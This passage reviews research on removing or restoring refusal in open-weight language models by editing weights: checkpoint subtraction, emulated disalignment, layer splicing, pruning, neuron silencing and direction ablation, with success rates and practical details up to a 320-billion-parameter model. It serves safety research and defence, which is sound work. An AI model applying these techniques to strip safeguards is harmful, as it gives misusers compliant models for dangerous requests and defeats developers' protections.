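Purpose-trained vectors still include some unwanted weight changes. *LSSF* repeated Bhardwaj and colleagues' method on newer models that had been fine-tuned to sort text into categories. On Llama 3.1, adding the whole vector reduced accuracy from 86% to 69% on news articles and from 63% to 25% on questions from Yahoo Answers. On Qwen 2.5, accuracy rose one point on the first task and fell five points on the second.

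As a remedy, *LSSF* keeps only the low-rank part of the safety vector, which lies along a few directions. It runs the aligned model on 128 harmful requests paired with refusals, finds the main directions of each layer's output, and projects the safety vector onto them. With a single direction u = (0.6, 0.8), a column (0.5, 0) of the safety vector becomes (0.18, 0.24), and the method discards the remainder, (0.32, −0.24). Directional ablation uses the same projection but removes the part that *LSSF* keeps. With the low-rank vector, Llama 3.1 scored 85% and 64% on the two tasks and refused every AdvBench request.

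*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) separates the shared and unique parts of task vectors by comparing several of them. For example, a vector for reading handwritten digits and one for reading house numbers in photographs both contain whatever is needed to recognise a digit. The method looks for directions that stay nearly unchanged when projected onto the column space of each vector in turn, treats them as shared, and subtracts them to leave the unique part. Subtracting only the unique part of a toxicity vector from a language model reduced toxicity on one benchmark by 47% and left its scores on general knowledge and reasoning about the same, whereas subtracting the whole vector lowered those scores.

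Another way to cancel what two checkpoints share is to train two copies of a model in opposite directions. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) trained one copy to begin its answers to harmful prompts with a refusal and the other to begin with agreement. If a weight of 0.50 rises to 0.58 in one copy and 0.52 in the other, subtracting gives 0.06, and the average rise of 0.05 cancels out. Kasliwal and colleagues also used gradients to restrict the change to under 5% of the parameters.

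Adding the vector for crime-related requests to a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model raised refusal of such requests from 34.8% to 90.8%, while refusal of harmless requests rose only from 1.4% to 2.8%. In Llama 3.1, a vector of similar strength made the model refuse 15.4% of harmless requests without the restriction, compared with 2.6% with it. Refusal can evidently be separated from most other abilities in weight space, at least with training aimed at separating it.

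### Moving along the safety update

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, isolated the effect of safety training by controlling the training themselves. They trained small transformers on an artificial language, first to follow instructions and then, in a separate stage, to give an empty answer to unsafe ones. Whether an instruction was unsafe depended on the combination of its parts, just as "design a bicycle" is harmless but "design a bomb" is not. The safety update ΔW is the change in a weight matrix during the last stage alone.

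They found that ΔW responds mainly to unsafe inputs and that its output lies in directions the earlier matrix W barely uses. In a toy example, W turns every input into (1, 0), and ΔW adds (0, 2) for unsafe inputs and nothing for safe ones. The edited matrix W + αΔW then gives (1, 0) for safe inputs and (1, 2α) for unsafe ones. At α = 0 the outputs are identical, so the model cannot distinguish safe inputs from unsafe ones. The outputs are 2 apart at α = 1 and 3 apart at α = 1.5.

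The trained models behaved much like this. Raising α from 0 to 1 separated unsafe inputs from safe ones, and raising it beyond 1 made the model trained with the weakest of the three safety-training methods considerably more robust to jailbreaks without hurting performance on safe inputs. An attacker who had ΔW could lower α instead, removing refusal with little other loss. Jain and colleagues also ran some analyses on Llama 2 and Llama 3, but those compared chat models with base models, so the difference again included instruction following.

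The full difference between an aligned model and its base does not extrapolate so well. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* reports that accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 75.4% just past the aligned model to 10.3% at twice the full difference. Accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell from 55.1% to 0.6%.

Between the two checkpoints, the same paper measured safety at nine mixtures for each of two models. ToxiGen is a test of toxic text on which higher scores are safer, and WMDP measures hazardous knowledge, so lower scores are safer. These are some of the results, with Gemma's IFEval scores alongside:

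| Share of base model | Gemma 3 12B: ToxiGen | WMDP | IFEval | Qwen 2.5 7B: ToxiGen | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (aligned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 58.4 |
| 10% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 30% | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 70% | 43.2 | 57.8 | 35.5 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 100% (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 | 60.3 | 60.8 |

Safety declined faster than usefulness. With one tenth of the base model mixed in, Gemma lost about two thirds of its advantage over the base model on ToxiGen but less than 2% on IFEval. Qwen lost its entire ToxiGen advantage with the same mixture. WMDP scores hardly changed because safety training had not removed the knowledge that WMDP tests. The aligned models already scored about as high as the base models, so subtraction had little to restore.

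ToxiGen is only a rough guide to what an attacker would get, because it does not measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. Gemma's score also stays within 0.1 points from the base model to the halfway mark, which looks more like the lowest score the test can give than constant toxicity in the model.

An older experiment that did count refusals got a different result. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) mixed the weights of the Llama 2 base and chat models in varying proportions and tested each mixture on 80 AdvBench requests. Near the chat model, the attack success rate stayed flat, so a small subtraction removed no measurable safety. Either Llama 2's refusals are harder to remove than those of the newer models, or refusals survive more subtraction than the behaviour that ToxiGen measures. No experiment has run the same test on Llama 2 and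 the newer models. Peng and colleagues detected refusals by searching for refusal phrases, which wrongly counted some of the base model's responses as refusals when it repeated the safety instructions in its prompt.

A limited search found no published test of subtraction against a tamper-resistant model. If the model has a public twin, the outcome at λ = 1 is certain. It is unknown how much refusal would remain at smaller values of λ, or when the attacker has only a base model instead of a true twin.

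### Random noise as a control

If an edit weakens refusal, the direction of the edit may not be the reason, since any large enough change might do the same. Peng and colleagues tested this on four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters by adding random noise to the weights:

θ′ = θ + αd

Peng and colleagues drew d at random and scaled it in each layer to the length of that layer's weights. If those weights have length 10, α = 0.1 adds noise of length 1. Small amounts of noise left refusal intact, but past a certain point it collapsed almost in a single step, even though the models could still write fluently. They call the region around the aligned model where refusal survives the safety basin. General ability declines gradually as the noise grows, with no such flat region. *HarmRLVR* (2025) later found a wide basin around another model, which complied with only 2.5% of harmful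 requests before any noise was added. Harmful training by reinforcement learning almost eliminated that basin.

Experiments should therefore compare subtraction with random changes of the same length. This would be easy, but neither of the experiments on mixtures did it. If τ is shorter than the basin is wide, random changes of that length leave refusal intact while subtracting τ removes it, so the direction of the change must matter.

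Direction matters for other changes. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 2 stayed safe over a much longer distance along the safety vector than along the direction in which harmful fine-tuning moves it. They describe the safe region as a narrow corridor. The corridor must end somewhere, because subtracting all of τ gives the base model.

The safety vector and the fine-tuning updates were almost exactly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006, whether the harmful training set had 10 examples or 500. Yang and colleagues emphasise that random directions scored higher, at 0.0085, but both figures are so close to zero that the difference is hard to interpret. The more useful finding is that fine-tuning attacks move the weights perpendicular to the safety vector rather than back along it, so a defence that blocks perpendicular movement may do nothing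 against subtraction. Yang and colleagues' defence penalises perpendicular movement during fine-tuning, so it can work only where the defender runs the training.

### Subtracting probabilities instead of weights

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Emulated Disalignment*, apply the same idea to a model's outputs. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Their method runs the base model and the aligned model side by side and chooses the next token from a combination of the two:

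p_new ∝ p_base^(1+α) / p_aligned^α

The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Taking logarithms makes the subtraction visible:

log p_new = log p_base − α(log p_aligned − log p_base) + constant

The bracketed term is a safety vector for probabilities. The method subtracts it from the base model rather than the aligned one, so the result is further from the aligned model than the base model is. With α = 1, the equivalent edit to the toy weight would be 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30.

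Suppose only two tokens are possible, "Sure" and "Sorry". The base model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the aligned model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With α = 1, "Sure" gets 0.6² / 0.1 = 3.6 and "Sorry" gets 0.4² / 0.9 = 0.18, which rescale to probabilities of about 95% and 5%. If the aligned model were more cautious and gave "Sure" only 0.01, the combination would choose "Sure" more than 99% of the time.

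One justification for the formula comes from the theory of fine-tuning, where alignment can be described as training a model to earn a high reward without straying too far from the base model. Under that description, the log-ratio of the aligned model's probabilities to the base model's equals the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Training the base model to earn a low reward would then produce the distribution above, which the formula gives without training. This equivalence is exact for whole answers but approximate when the model picks one token at a time.

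Zhou and colleagues tested four pairs of seven-billion-parameter models on three sets of prompts, half of them harmless, and two automatic classifiers judged the answers. These are the average shares of harmful answers:

| Pair | Aligned model | Base model | Base model contrasted with itself | Emulated disalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 5.5% | 19.5% | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Llama 2 | 2.1% | 21.3% | 28.0% | 37.0% |
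| Mistral | 11.1% | 15.3% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Alpaca | 9.0% | 27.4% | 47.5% | 57.6% |

In the first two columns, the models had a system prompt telling them to be malicious. The third column is a control that replaces the aligned model with the base model under a benign prompt. Zhou and colleagues write that their method doubles the harmfulness of base models. The averages rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, and for three of the four pairs the control accounts for a good part of the rise. The aligned model still added 6 to 10 points in every pair, so its safety training contributed to the harm.

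Zhou and colleagues trained a series of models from one base, each with stronger safety training than the last, to test whether safer models produce more harmful output when reversed. They generally did, and the reversed output was even more harmful than that of models trained directly to be harmful. The exception was the safest models, whose reversed versions tended to give short answers that could do little damage. A developer could weaken this attack by training less for safety, but ordinary users would then have a less safe model.

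Emulated disalignment is related to weight arithmetic but does not change the weights. The attacker has to run two models for every answer, and the models must share a vocabulary but can have different architectures. *The Geometry of Refusal* (2026), which is unrelated to Wollschläger and colleagues' work of a similar name, subtracts a comparable difference computed within a single model, so it needs no second checkpoint.

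### Is the base model a safety floor?

The safety-floor argument, that a mixture adds no new risk because the base model is already public, has some merit. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, a base model given only a malicious prompt produced harmful answers about ten times as often as the aligned Llama 2 did. A skilled misuser who has the base model doesn't need to subtract checkpoints to get harmful answers.

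But the measurements in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* do not quite support it. All nine Qwen mixtures scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the base model on ToxiGen, and some mixtures of both models scored slightly above their base models on hazardous knowledge. These differences are small and may be noise. Emulated disalignment is a clearer counterexample because it used two published models to produce more harmful output than the base model alone. Extrapolating the weights past the base model might do the same, but no experiment cited here tried it.

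The objection about convenience is more serious, and the scores for instruction following and mathematics quantify it. The Gemma base model scored 19.4% on IFEval and 16.3% on hard mathematics problems. The mixture with nine tenths of the aligned model scored 76.2% and 55.1%, yet its ToxiGen score was already much closer to the base model's than to the aligned model's. Someone with little skill may be unable to get a workable plan or a debugged program from the base model. Such mixtures would be more dangerous than either published checkpoint if they also comply with harmful requests, but nobody has measured this for these two models.

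Developers who publish a base model and an aligned model therefore ought to assess them together, including what someone can build by combining them. Withholding the base model would prevent the subtraction but would hinder some research on base models. It also would not protect the aligned model from directional ablation, which needs only one checkpoint.

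## Can safety be removed by swapping layers or switching off neurons?

Checkpoint subtraction changes weights throughout a model. Splicing copies only some weights from one checkpoint, the donor, and leaves the rest of the other checkpoint, the recipient, alone. A mask m marks the choice, with a 1 at each position to copy and a 0 everywhere else:

θ′ = (1 − m) ⊙ θ_recipient + m ⊙ θ_donor

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying position by position. With recipient weights (0.50, 0.90, −0.20), donor weights (0.70, 0.40, −0.10) and the mask (0, 1, 1), the result is (0.50, 0.40, −0.10). If the recipient is an aligned model and the donor is its base model, splicing subtracts the safety vector at full strength where the mask is 1 and changes nothing elsewhere. A mask of all ones returns the donor, which the attacker already has. The attacker therefore wants a mask that removes refusal but leaves most of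 the recipient in place.

Both models need the same architecture, or the copied matrices will not fit. As with checkpoint subtraction, they usually also need a common ancestor, so that weights in the same position play the same role in both.

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured this compatibility in *CNT*, a study of copying small numbers of weights between models. They copied a random tenth of the donor's weights and checked how far the recipient's predictions moved. The aligned Llama 3 8B model's predictions moved about four times as far when the donor was the Llama 3.1 base model as when it was Llama 3's own base model. Using the closer donor also improved their attack's HarmBench result by over 20% and the edited model's MMLU score by more than two points.

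### Copying refusal into a model that lacks it

Zong and colleagues took two pairs of models, copied weights from the aligned model in each pair into the unaligned one, and counted how many refusals transferred. One pair was RealSafe-R1-7B, trained on about 15,000 safety examples, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model. The other was a safety-tuned Llama and Llama 3.1 8B. The safety-tuned Llama started from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1, so if its partner is the base model, the two also differ in instruction training.

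For each pair they kept up to 30 requests from each of three sets of harmful prompts. The aligned model refused every request they kept, and its partner answered every one. A hybrid that refuses all 30 has therefore recovered all the tested refusals. These are the numbers of refusals:

| Weights copied from the aligned model | Qwen pair: TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench | Llama pair: TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
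|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All MLP weights | 19 | 17 | 27 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| All attention weights | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| First half of the layers | 8 | 11 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Second half of the layers | 9 | 11 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Five middle layers | 8 | 2 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every column, MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as attention weights. In a larger test on the Qwen pair, the MLP hybrid refused 61 of 100 harmful requests, while the attention hybrid refused 8. The MLP hybrid also refused more harmless requests, 33 of 100 compared with 2.

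MLP blocks hold about four times as many weights as attention in Llama 3.1 8B and about seven times as many in the Qwen model, so copying all the MLP weights replaces most of the network. The experiment shows that refusal depends mainly on the MLP weights, but not that an average MLP weight matters more than an average attention weight.

In Zong and colleagues' block-by-block search, each block held the MLP weights of four layers. Layers 8–11 came first in all six searches, which covered two model pairs and three sets of requests. But a tie-breaking rule decided both searches on SGXSTest, where no single block restored any refusals in the Llama pair and five of the seven blocks tied in the Qwen pair. In the larger test, layers 8–11 restored 13 of 100 refusals on their own, and layers 20–23 restored 11. Refusal therefore seems mildly concentrated in the middle of the network rather than stored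 in one place.

In five of the six searches, adding aligned blocks lowered refusals at some point. On TwinPrompt, the Qwen hybrid refused 24 of 30 requests with six aligned blocks and 19 with all seven. In the larger test, adding the last block lowered refusals from 64 to 61, which could be chance, and raised over-refusals from 23 to 33. Adding aligned weights does not always make a model safer, probably because each block's effect depends on which other blocks are present.

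### What restoring refusal implies about removing it

None of these experiments was designed to remove refusal, but each hybrid can also be read as an aligned model with some of its weights replaced. For example, a partner that has received the aligned model's attention weights is also an aligned model that has received the partner's MLP weights, apart from the embeddings and a few small components. On that reading, replacing all of RealSafe's MLP weights would leave it refusing about 8 of the 100 requests it used to refuse. Replacing its attention weights would leave it refusing about 61, replacing the second half of its layers about 24, and replacing the first half about 44.

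So large swaps probably remove a lot of refusal. But they also make the model mostly the same as its partner, so an attacker who already has the partner gains little. Replacing only a small part of the aligned model is a more worrying attack, but the results for small blocks can't be used to predict how well it would work.

Copying a layer into the partner doesn't show how much refusal would disappear if that layer were replaced in the aligned model. If refusal needs one layer to recognise harm and a later layer to begin the refusal, copying either one alone restores nothing, but replacing either one removes refusal completely. If two layers can each trigger refusal on their own, copying either one restores refusal, but replacing only one removes nothing. The 13 refusals restored by layers 8–11 are compatible with both arrangements, so an attacker who replaced those layers might remove 13%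 of refusals, nearly all of them or none.

There is very little direct evidence on attacks that splice whole layers. The half-model hybrids come closest, but Zong and colleagues counted refusals and did not test whether the hybrids kept their other abilities. The study of brain organization that copied whole layers from a reasoning-trained model shows that such hybrids can run without further training, but it was not about refusal. Defenders should treat whole-layer splicing as a plausible attack whose effects are mostly unmeasured.

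### Moving a few weights from the base model

The evidence for splicing at a finer grain is much better. Zhao, Gong and colleagues took five aligned models, with 3 to 16 billion parameters, and copied weights into each from its base model. They moved between 0.012% and 0.24% of the weights across their experiments on removing and adding safety, and an average of 0.14% when removing it.

Harmful compliance on HarmBench rose by an average of 77 percentage points, which *CNT* reports as 77% "function degradation". MMLU scores fell by 1.37 points on average. Nearly all of that drop came from Yi 1.5, which lost 6.2 points and was unusually incompatible with its donor. The other four models lost about 0.2 points on average.

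The edited Llama 3 model complied with about 95% of HarmBench requests and scored 68.1 on MMLU, almost the same as before the edit. It lost its refusals but kept the knowledge that MMLU measures, a combination that has not been tested in experiments on averaging checkpoints. The donor was an ordinary base model that its developer had already published, so the result bears on the argument that mixing two published checkpoints adds no new risk.

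The method has no training step, but it scores each weight using gradients of a loss, computed at points between the two checkpoints. It then copies the weights with the highest scores. Its use of gradients makes it a borderline case of weight arithmetic, like LED-Merging. The process took about an hour and a half on one data-centre GPU. A defence that makes gradients uninformative might interfere with the choice of weights, but it could not prevent the copying.

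Which weights are copied seems to matter. In a separate experiment, Zhao, Gong and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model to produce more stereotypes, then tried to undo this by copying weights back from the original. Copying the chosen weights lowered a stereotype score from 77.5 to 64.7, while copying the same number of random weights lowered it only to 77.1. They did not report a comparison with random weights for refusal.

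They also copied weights from one layer at a time in two Llama models, and copying the middle layers removed refusal most effectively. This agrees with Zong and colleagues' result and is more relevant to an attacker because the experiment measured removal directly.

The same method can also strengthen safety. Copying about 0.02% of the weights from an aligned Llama 3 into two derivatives with weak safety training improved their handling of harmful and harmless requests by about 41 points.

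### Switching neurons off

If every donor weight is zero, the splicing formula becomes

θ′ = (1 − m) ⊙ θ_recipient

which is pruning. The attacker no longer needs a second checkpoint. Applied to the toy weights above, the same mask gives (0.50, 0, 0).

Zeroing weights does not always remove refusal, even when replacing them with a base model's weights does. Zhao, Gong and colleagues cut Llama 3's refusals of harmful requests to under 1% by copying base-model values into a set of its weights. When they zeroed the same weights instead, the model still refused every harmful request, and its MMLU score fell to 62.9. They suggest that the base model's weights produce activations that counteract refusal, which zeros cannot do. So if a model still refuses after a defender zeroes a set of weights, the defender can't conclude that splicing those weights would also fail to remove refusal.

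Pruning attacks work when they remove the right weights. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, estimated how much each weight of two Llama 2 chat models contributed to refusals and how much to ordinary answers. Removing the weights that were important for refusals but not for ordinary answers, about 3% of the parameters, raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%. One of their methods for scoring weights used gradients, and another needed only forward passes.

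However, Wei and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. *TwinBreak* later retested the method on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 with stricter judges. Its success rate on HarmBench was 93%, according to a safety classifier. But on StrongREJECT, which grades how detailed and convincing answers are, it scored only 0.40 out of 1, compared with 0.61 for directional ablation. The pruned model had stopped refusing, but many of its answers were incoherent or repetitive, and so not much use to a misuser.

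More recent attacks target neurons instead of individual weights to try to avoid this damage. In *NeuroStrike*, Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained small, separate classifiers to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the activations inside MLP layers. They then silenced the neurons that contributed most to recognising harm. Training the classifiers doesn't change the language model's weights.

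*TwinBreak* compares activations on pairs of nearly identical prompts, one harmful and one harmless, so that differences in topic and grammar largely cancel out. It also avoids pruning parameters that the model needs for ordinary language, because without that protection the pruned Llama 2 produced nonsense. *TwinBreak* prunes in several rounds because some safety-related parameters show up only after others are removed. Removing as many parameters in a single round worked less well and did more damage.

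Close matching between prompts helped *TwinBreak* but made directional ablation fail in the small Qwen experiment on topic-matched prompts. The two methods use the comparison between prompts differently, so the results do not necessarily conflict. But a prompt set that fails for one kind of edit may work for another.

*GateBreaker* (Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small MLPs called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. It finds the experts that harmful prompts use most and switches off their neurons that respond more strongly to harm. An earlier method that switched off entire experts had an average success rate of 29.9% on the same eight models, less than half of *GateBreaker*'s.

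| Attack | Models tested | Harmful compliance before | After | Effect on ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NeuroStrike* | 11 | 12.1% | 76.9% | From a gain of 0.3 points to a loss of 6.4, on six tests |
| *GateBreaker* | 8, all mixture-of-experts | 7.4% | 64.9% | Losses of 2.4 to 6.6 points, on five tests |
| *TwinBreak* | 16 | 0.06 (graded, out of 1) | 0.74 (graded) | Average loss of 1.2 points, on one test |

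The table can't be used to rank the methods, because the figures are averages over different models and *TwinBreak*'s graded score is not a share of requests. The *NeuroStrike* baseline of 12.1% includes two models distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model that had already lost much of their safety. The other nine complied with 0.6% to 5.1% of requests before the attack. After the attack, success ranged from 41% for a small Gemma model to 89% for Phi-4. Training for long reasoning offered no obvious protection, since the reasoning model QwQ-32B went from 2.9% to 85.3%.

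*TwinBreak* compared its method with directional ablation on all 16 models, and ablation averaged 0.58. Ablation scored lower partly because its software found no working direction for two Gemma models. On the other 14, *TwinBreak* averaged about 0.75 and ablation about 0.66. *TwinBreak*'s figure for loss of ability is an average over its pruning rounds, so the finished models may have lost somewhat more.

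Its standard procedure uses the pruned model only for the opening of each answer and then switches back to the original model, which limits the damage to the answer's quality. The original model rarely refuses after that opening, which suggests that safety training in these models acts mostly on the first few words.

*NeuroStrike* and *GateBreaker* silence neurons while the model runs rather than changing the stored weights, mainly for convenience. Pruning could achieve the same effect, because a neuron adds nothing to the residual stream if either its output or the weights that carry that output are set to zero.

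### Reusing the same neurons on related models

An attacker may not need to repeat the analysis for every model. In *NeuroStrike*, Wu and colleagues identified neurons in each parent model, then silenced those at the same positions in 11 models that other developers had fine-tuned from the parents for uses such as medicine, programming and Japanese. Average compliance rose from 25.1% to 78.5%, within two percentage points of the result on the parents. In five distilled models, which were trained on the outputs of a larger model, it rose from 41.5% to 77.7%.

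*GateBreaker* did the same for eight relatives of mixture-of-experts models, and average compliance with harmful requests rose from about 18% to about two thirds. Three models derived from gpt-oss-20b, for mathematics, marketing and Italian, went from below 1% to between 73% and 84%. The attack was weaker on a reasoning version of Qwen3, which reached only 32.3%. One coding model already complied with 88.9% of harmful requests before the attack, so it had few refusals left to remove.

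These results make sense if fine-tuning leaves most neurons in their original roles, which is also why checkpoint subtraction works between related models. For anyone who publishes a fine-tuned version of an open-weight model, keeping the fine-tuning data secret does not help much if the attacker can study the parent, and ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety before any attack begins. Neither transfer experiment tested whether attacking neurons found in an undefended parent also works on a deliberately hardened version.

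### How small is the part that matters?

Some attacks need to disable very few neurons. In *CircuitBreak*, Ying (2026) removed 29 to 150 neurons, at most 0.04% of the MLP, from each of ten models. In the four models with individually reported results, compliance rose from 2–9% to about 88%. The search accounts for neurons already removed, because a neuron that looks unimportant in an intact model may matter once others are gone.

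*A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) reports attacks on seven Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Holding a single neuron's activation at a constant value gave an average attack success rate of 91.7%, but lowered MMLU scores by 8.8 points on average. Adjusting the value to each prompt reduced that loss to 0.6 points, with a success rate of 90.4%.

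The method Kazemi and colleagues used is a borderline case of pruning. They used gradients to find candidate neurons, then pushed the chosen neuron's activation away from its value on harmful prompts, often far outside its usual range, instead of setting it to zero. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. Holding the activation at a large constant therefore adds the same large vector at every token, much like steering a model by adding a direction to the stream. The result shows that manipulating one neuron can disrupt refusal, but not that refusal is stored in that neuron.

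The same caution applies to all of these counts, from 3% of parameters down to one neuron, because each is the size of a set that was enough to break refusal under a particular edit. Many different small sets may work, since a process with several necessary steps can fail at any of them. Kazemi and colleagues report several neurons in these models that can each be used alone to break refusal.

Other measurements suggest that refusal is fairly spread out. When *GateBreaker* silenced neurons only in the first half of the layers, average compliance reached 40.8%, compared with 64.9% when it silenced neurons in all layers. In mixture-of-experts models, the neurons that mattered were split between shared experts, which process every token, and experts that the router selects, in proportions that varied by model.

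Kazemi and colleagues found that in the base versions of four Qwen3 models, which had not yet had safety training, the chosen neurons already responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons mostly fired on the harmful words themselves in the base models, whereas in the aligned models they fired at the tokens just before the answer, where refusal is decided. Alignment training seems to have connected an existing signal to refusal, and an attacker can break that connection without erasing the signal.

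Disabling a small set of neurons may be enough to break refusal because nothing else in the model takes over. To prevent this, *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) and *Mask2Shield* (2026) both disable safety-related neurons during training so that the model learns to refuse without them. An attacker then has to remove more of the network, and is more likely to damage the abilities they wanted to keep.

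## How well do these edits work on current models, and what do they cost?

Most of the models in the experiments above date from 2023 to 2025. In 2026 the developer of Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, a newer editing method, reported that direction-based edits usually work on older models but often fail on the latest ones. Young tested this claim in November 2026.

Arbitrary-Rank Ablation records the outputs of each matrix it edits on harmful and harmless prompts. It then fits an update that moves the outputs for harmful prompts towards those for harmless prompts, while keeping the outputs for harmless prompts where they were. Because it solves a small optimisation problem for every matrix, it is only a borderline case of weight arithmetic.

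### Are newer releases harder to edit?

Young compared five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same developer. Every model received one Arbitrary-Rank edit and three direction-based edits: the plain difference in means, a norm-preserving version, and one that removes several directions found with a self-organising map. The smallest pair also received a fourth direction-based edit.

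Each search had 100 trials. Young kept the trial with the fewest refusals among those that hardly changed the first token of the model's answers to harmless prompts. The selected models then answered 972 harmful prompts that the searches had not used, and WildGuard, a language model trained to judge such answers, counted the refusals. These are the shares of prompts refused, with the older release first:

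| Pair | Unedited | Direction-based edits, average | Direction-based edits, lowest | Arbitrary-Rank Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B → Qwen 3.8 27B | 76.8% → 89.9% | 31.3% → 42.1% | 3.9% → 14.0% | 6.1% → 40.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B → Gemma 4 31B | 88.3% → 89.3% | 61.4% → 66.1% | 45.2% → 40.4% | 26.6% → 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B → Olmo 3.1 32B | 83.2% → 84.1% | 21.5% → 58.3% | 3.6% → 41.7% | 13.3% → 10.8% |
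| Mistral Small, 2024 → 2025 | 55.7% → 73.6% | 14.5% → 13.2% | 3.7% → 4.0% | 4.9% → 4.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B → Qwen 3.5 4B | 72.1% → 88.5% | 24.8% → 42.1% | 12.2% → 18.0% | 4.7% → 18.9% |

Compared with the older releases, the newer ones kept between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal after direction-based edits, and between 26 points less and 34 points more after Arbitrary-Rank Ablation. The OLMo pair fits the developer's claim well, since the newer model kept far more refusal than the older one after direction-based edits but not after Arbitrary-Rank Ablation. The claim fits the larger Qwen pair badly, because the newer model kept more refusal after both.

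Averages across methods also understate what an attacker can do, since an attacker can try every method and keep the best result. For each newer model, at least one edit cut the refusal rate to 18% or less, and one cut Gemma 4's to 0.6%. The plain difference-in-means edit did not reduce Gemma 4's refusal rate (89.3% before, 90.1% after), so an evaluator who tried only that edit would have concluded that the model was robust.

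Gemma and OLMo are difficult to edit partly because a normalisation step rescales each number in a layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which can undo part of the projection. For example, if the refusal direction is r = (0.6, 0.8), an edited matrix might write (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r. If the normalisation step doubles the second number, the vector added to the stream is (0.8, −1.2), whose component along r is −0.48.

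Young corrected the norm-preserving edit for this rescaling, and refusal fell by a further 3 to 20 points on the four affected models. Under that edit, the gap between the two OLMo releases shrank only from 61 to 57 points, so the rescaling does not explain the gap. The correction also seriously damaged Gemma 4's other abilities.

### How much the comparison can support

Arbitrary-Rank Ablation uses a partly random search, and Young ran it only once per model in the four larger pairs. Repeating every search on the smallest pair with a different random seed changed the refusal rate by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. The newer model in that pair had put the attacker at a 14-point disadvantage under Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, but this gap disappeared on the repeat. Young tried two statistical models that account for this variation, and only the OLMo increase under direction-based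 edits was clearly larger than chance in both.

The choice of prompts also matters. Of the 972 prompts, 200 were requests for malicious code that Young had compiled, and the rest came from four public test sets. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma's refusal rate was 49 points higher than the older one's on the malicious-code prompts, but 7 points lower on the public sets.

The models also answered with their reasoning mode switched off, so the results may not apply to the way people often use them. An attacker can also go beyond 100 trials. Young tested eight edited models that other people had published, and four of them refused less than Young's best edit of the same original. One edited Qwen 3.8 refused 1.4% of the prompts, compared with 14.0% for Young's best edit, and its scores on other tasks were within a point of the original's. The percentages in the table are therefore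 upper limits on how often a model would still refuse after a determined attacker had edited it.

### One direction in a 320-billion-parameter model

*How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, published in September 2026, applied the ordinary single-direction edit to GLM-5.3-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 320 billion parameters. Two features of the model's architecture do not fit the edit's assumptions, and its compressed number format causes another problem.

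Most of this model's layers contain 288 routed experts, each of which writes to the residual stream. The usual software finds matrices by name, and it misses the experts because the model stores all of a layer's experts in a single block. The software therefore edits less than 1% of the matrices that write to the stream, and it gives no warning. In a test on 256 harmful prompts, editing only those matrices lowered the refusal rate from 94.9% to 88.3%, while editing every matrix that writes to the stream lowered it to 17.3%.

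The edit has to cover nearly all the groups of weight matrices at once to work well. Editing only the attention matrices lowered the refusal rate by 3.9 points, only the ordinary MLP matrices and shared experts by 1.6, and only the routed experts by 14.8. These add up to about 20 points, but editing all three groups together lowered the rate by 77.6, probably because any group left unedited can still write the refusal direction to the residual stream.

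The model also has four parallel residual streams instead of one, and mixes them between layers. This gives no protection, because the mixing only multiplies each stream by a single number and adds the results. If one stream holds (0.8, −0.6) and another holds (−0.4, 0.3), neither has a component along r, so no weighted sum of them does either. A design that also rotated the vector within each stream could reintroduce a component along r.

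The number format caused more trouble because the published weights are 8-bit numbers, and rounding an edited matrix back to 8 bits restores some of the component that the projection removed. In one test, the expected refusal rate without rounding was about 3%, but the saved model refused 19%. Repeating the projection and rounding lowered this to 9%. The whole edit needed eight data-centre GPUs, and writing to disk took about five minutes.

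On six of seven harmful test sets, refusal rates fell from 92–100% to 8–48%. On the seventh, which contains many questions that are sensitive rather than harmful, the rate fell from 51% to 10%. Many of the remaining refusals were on particular subjects. On StrongREJECT, the edited model still refused 62% of requests about violence, 50% about sexual content and 48% about hate, but only 15% about illegal goods. On HarmBench, it refused none of the 31 requests about cybercrime.

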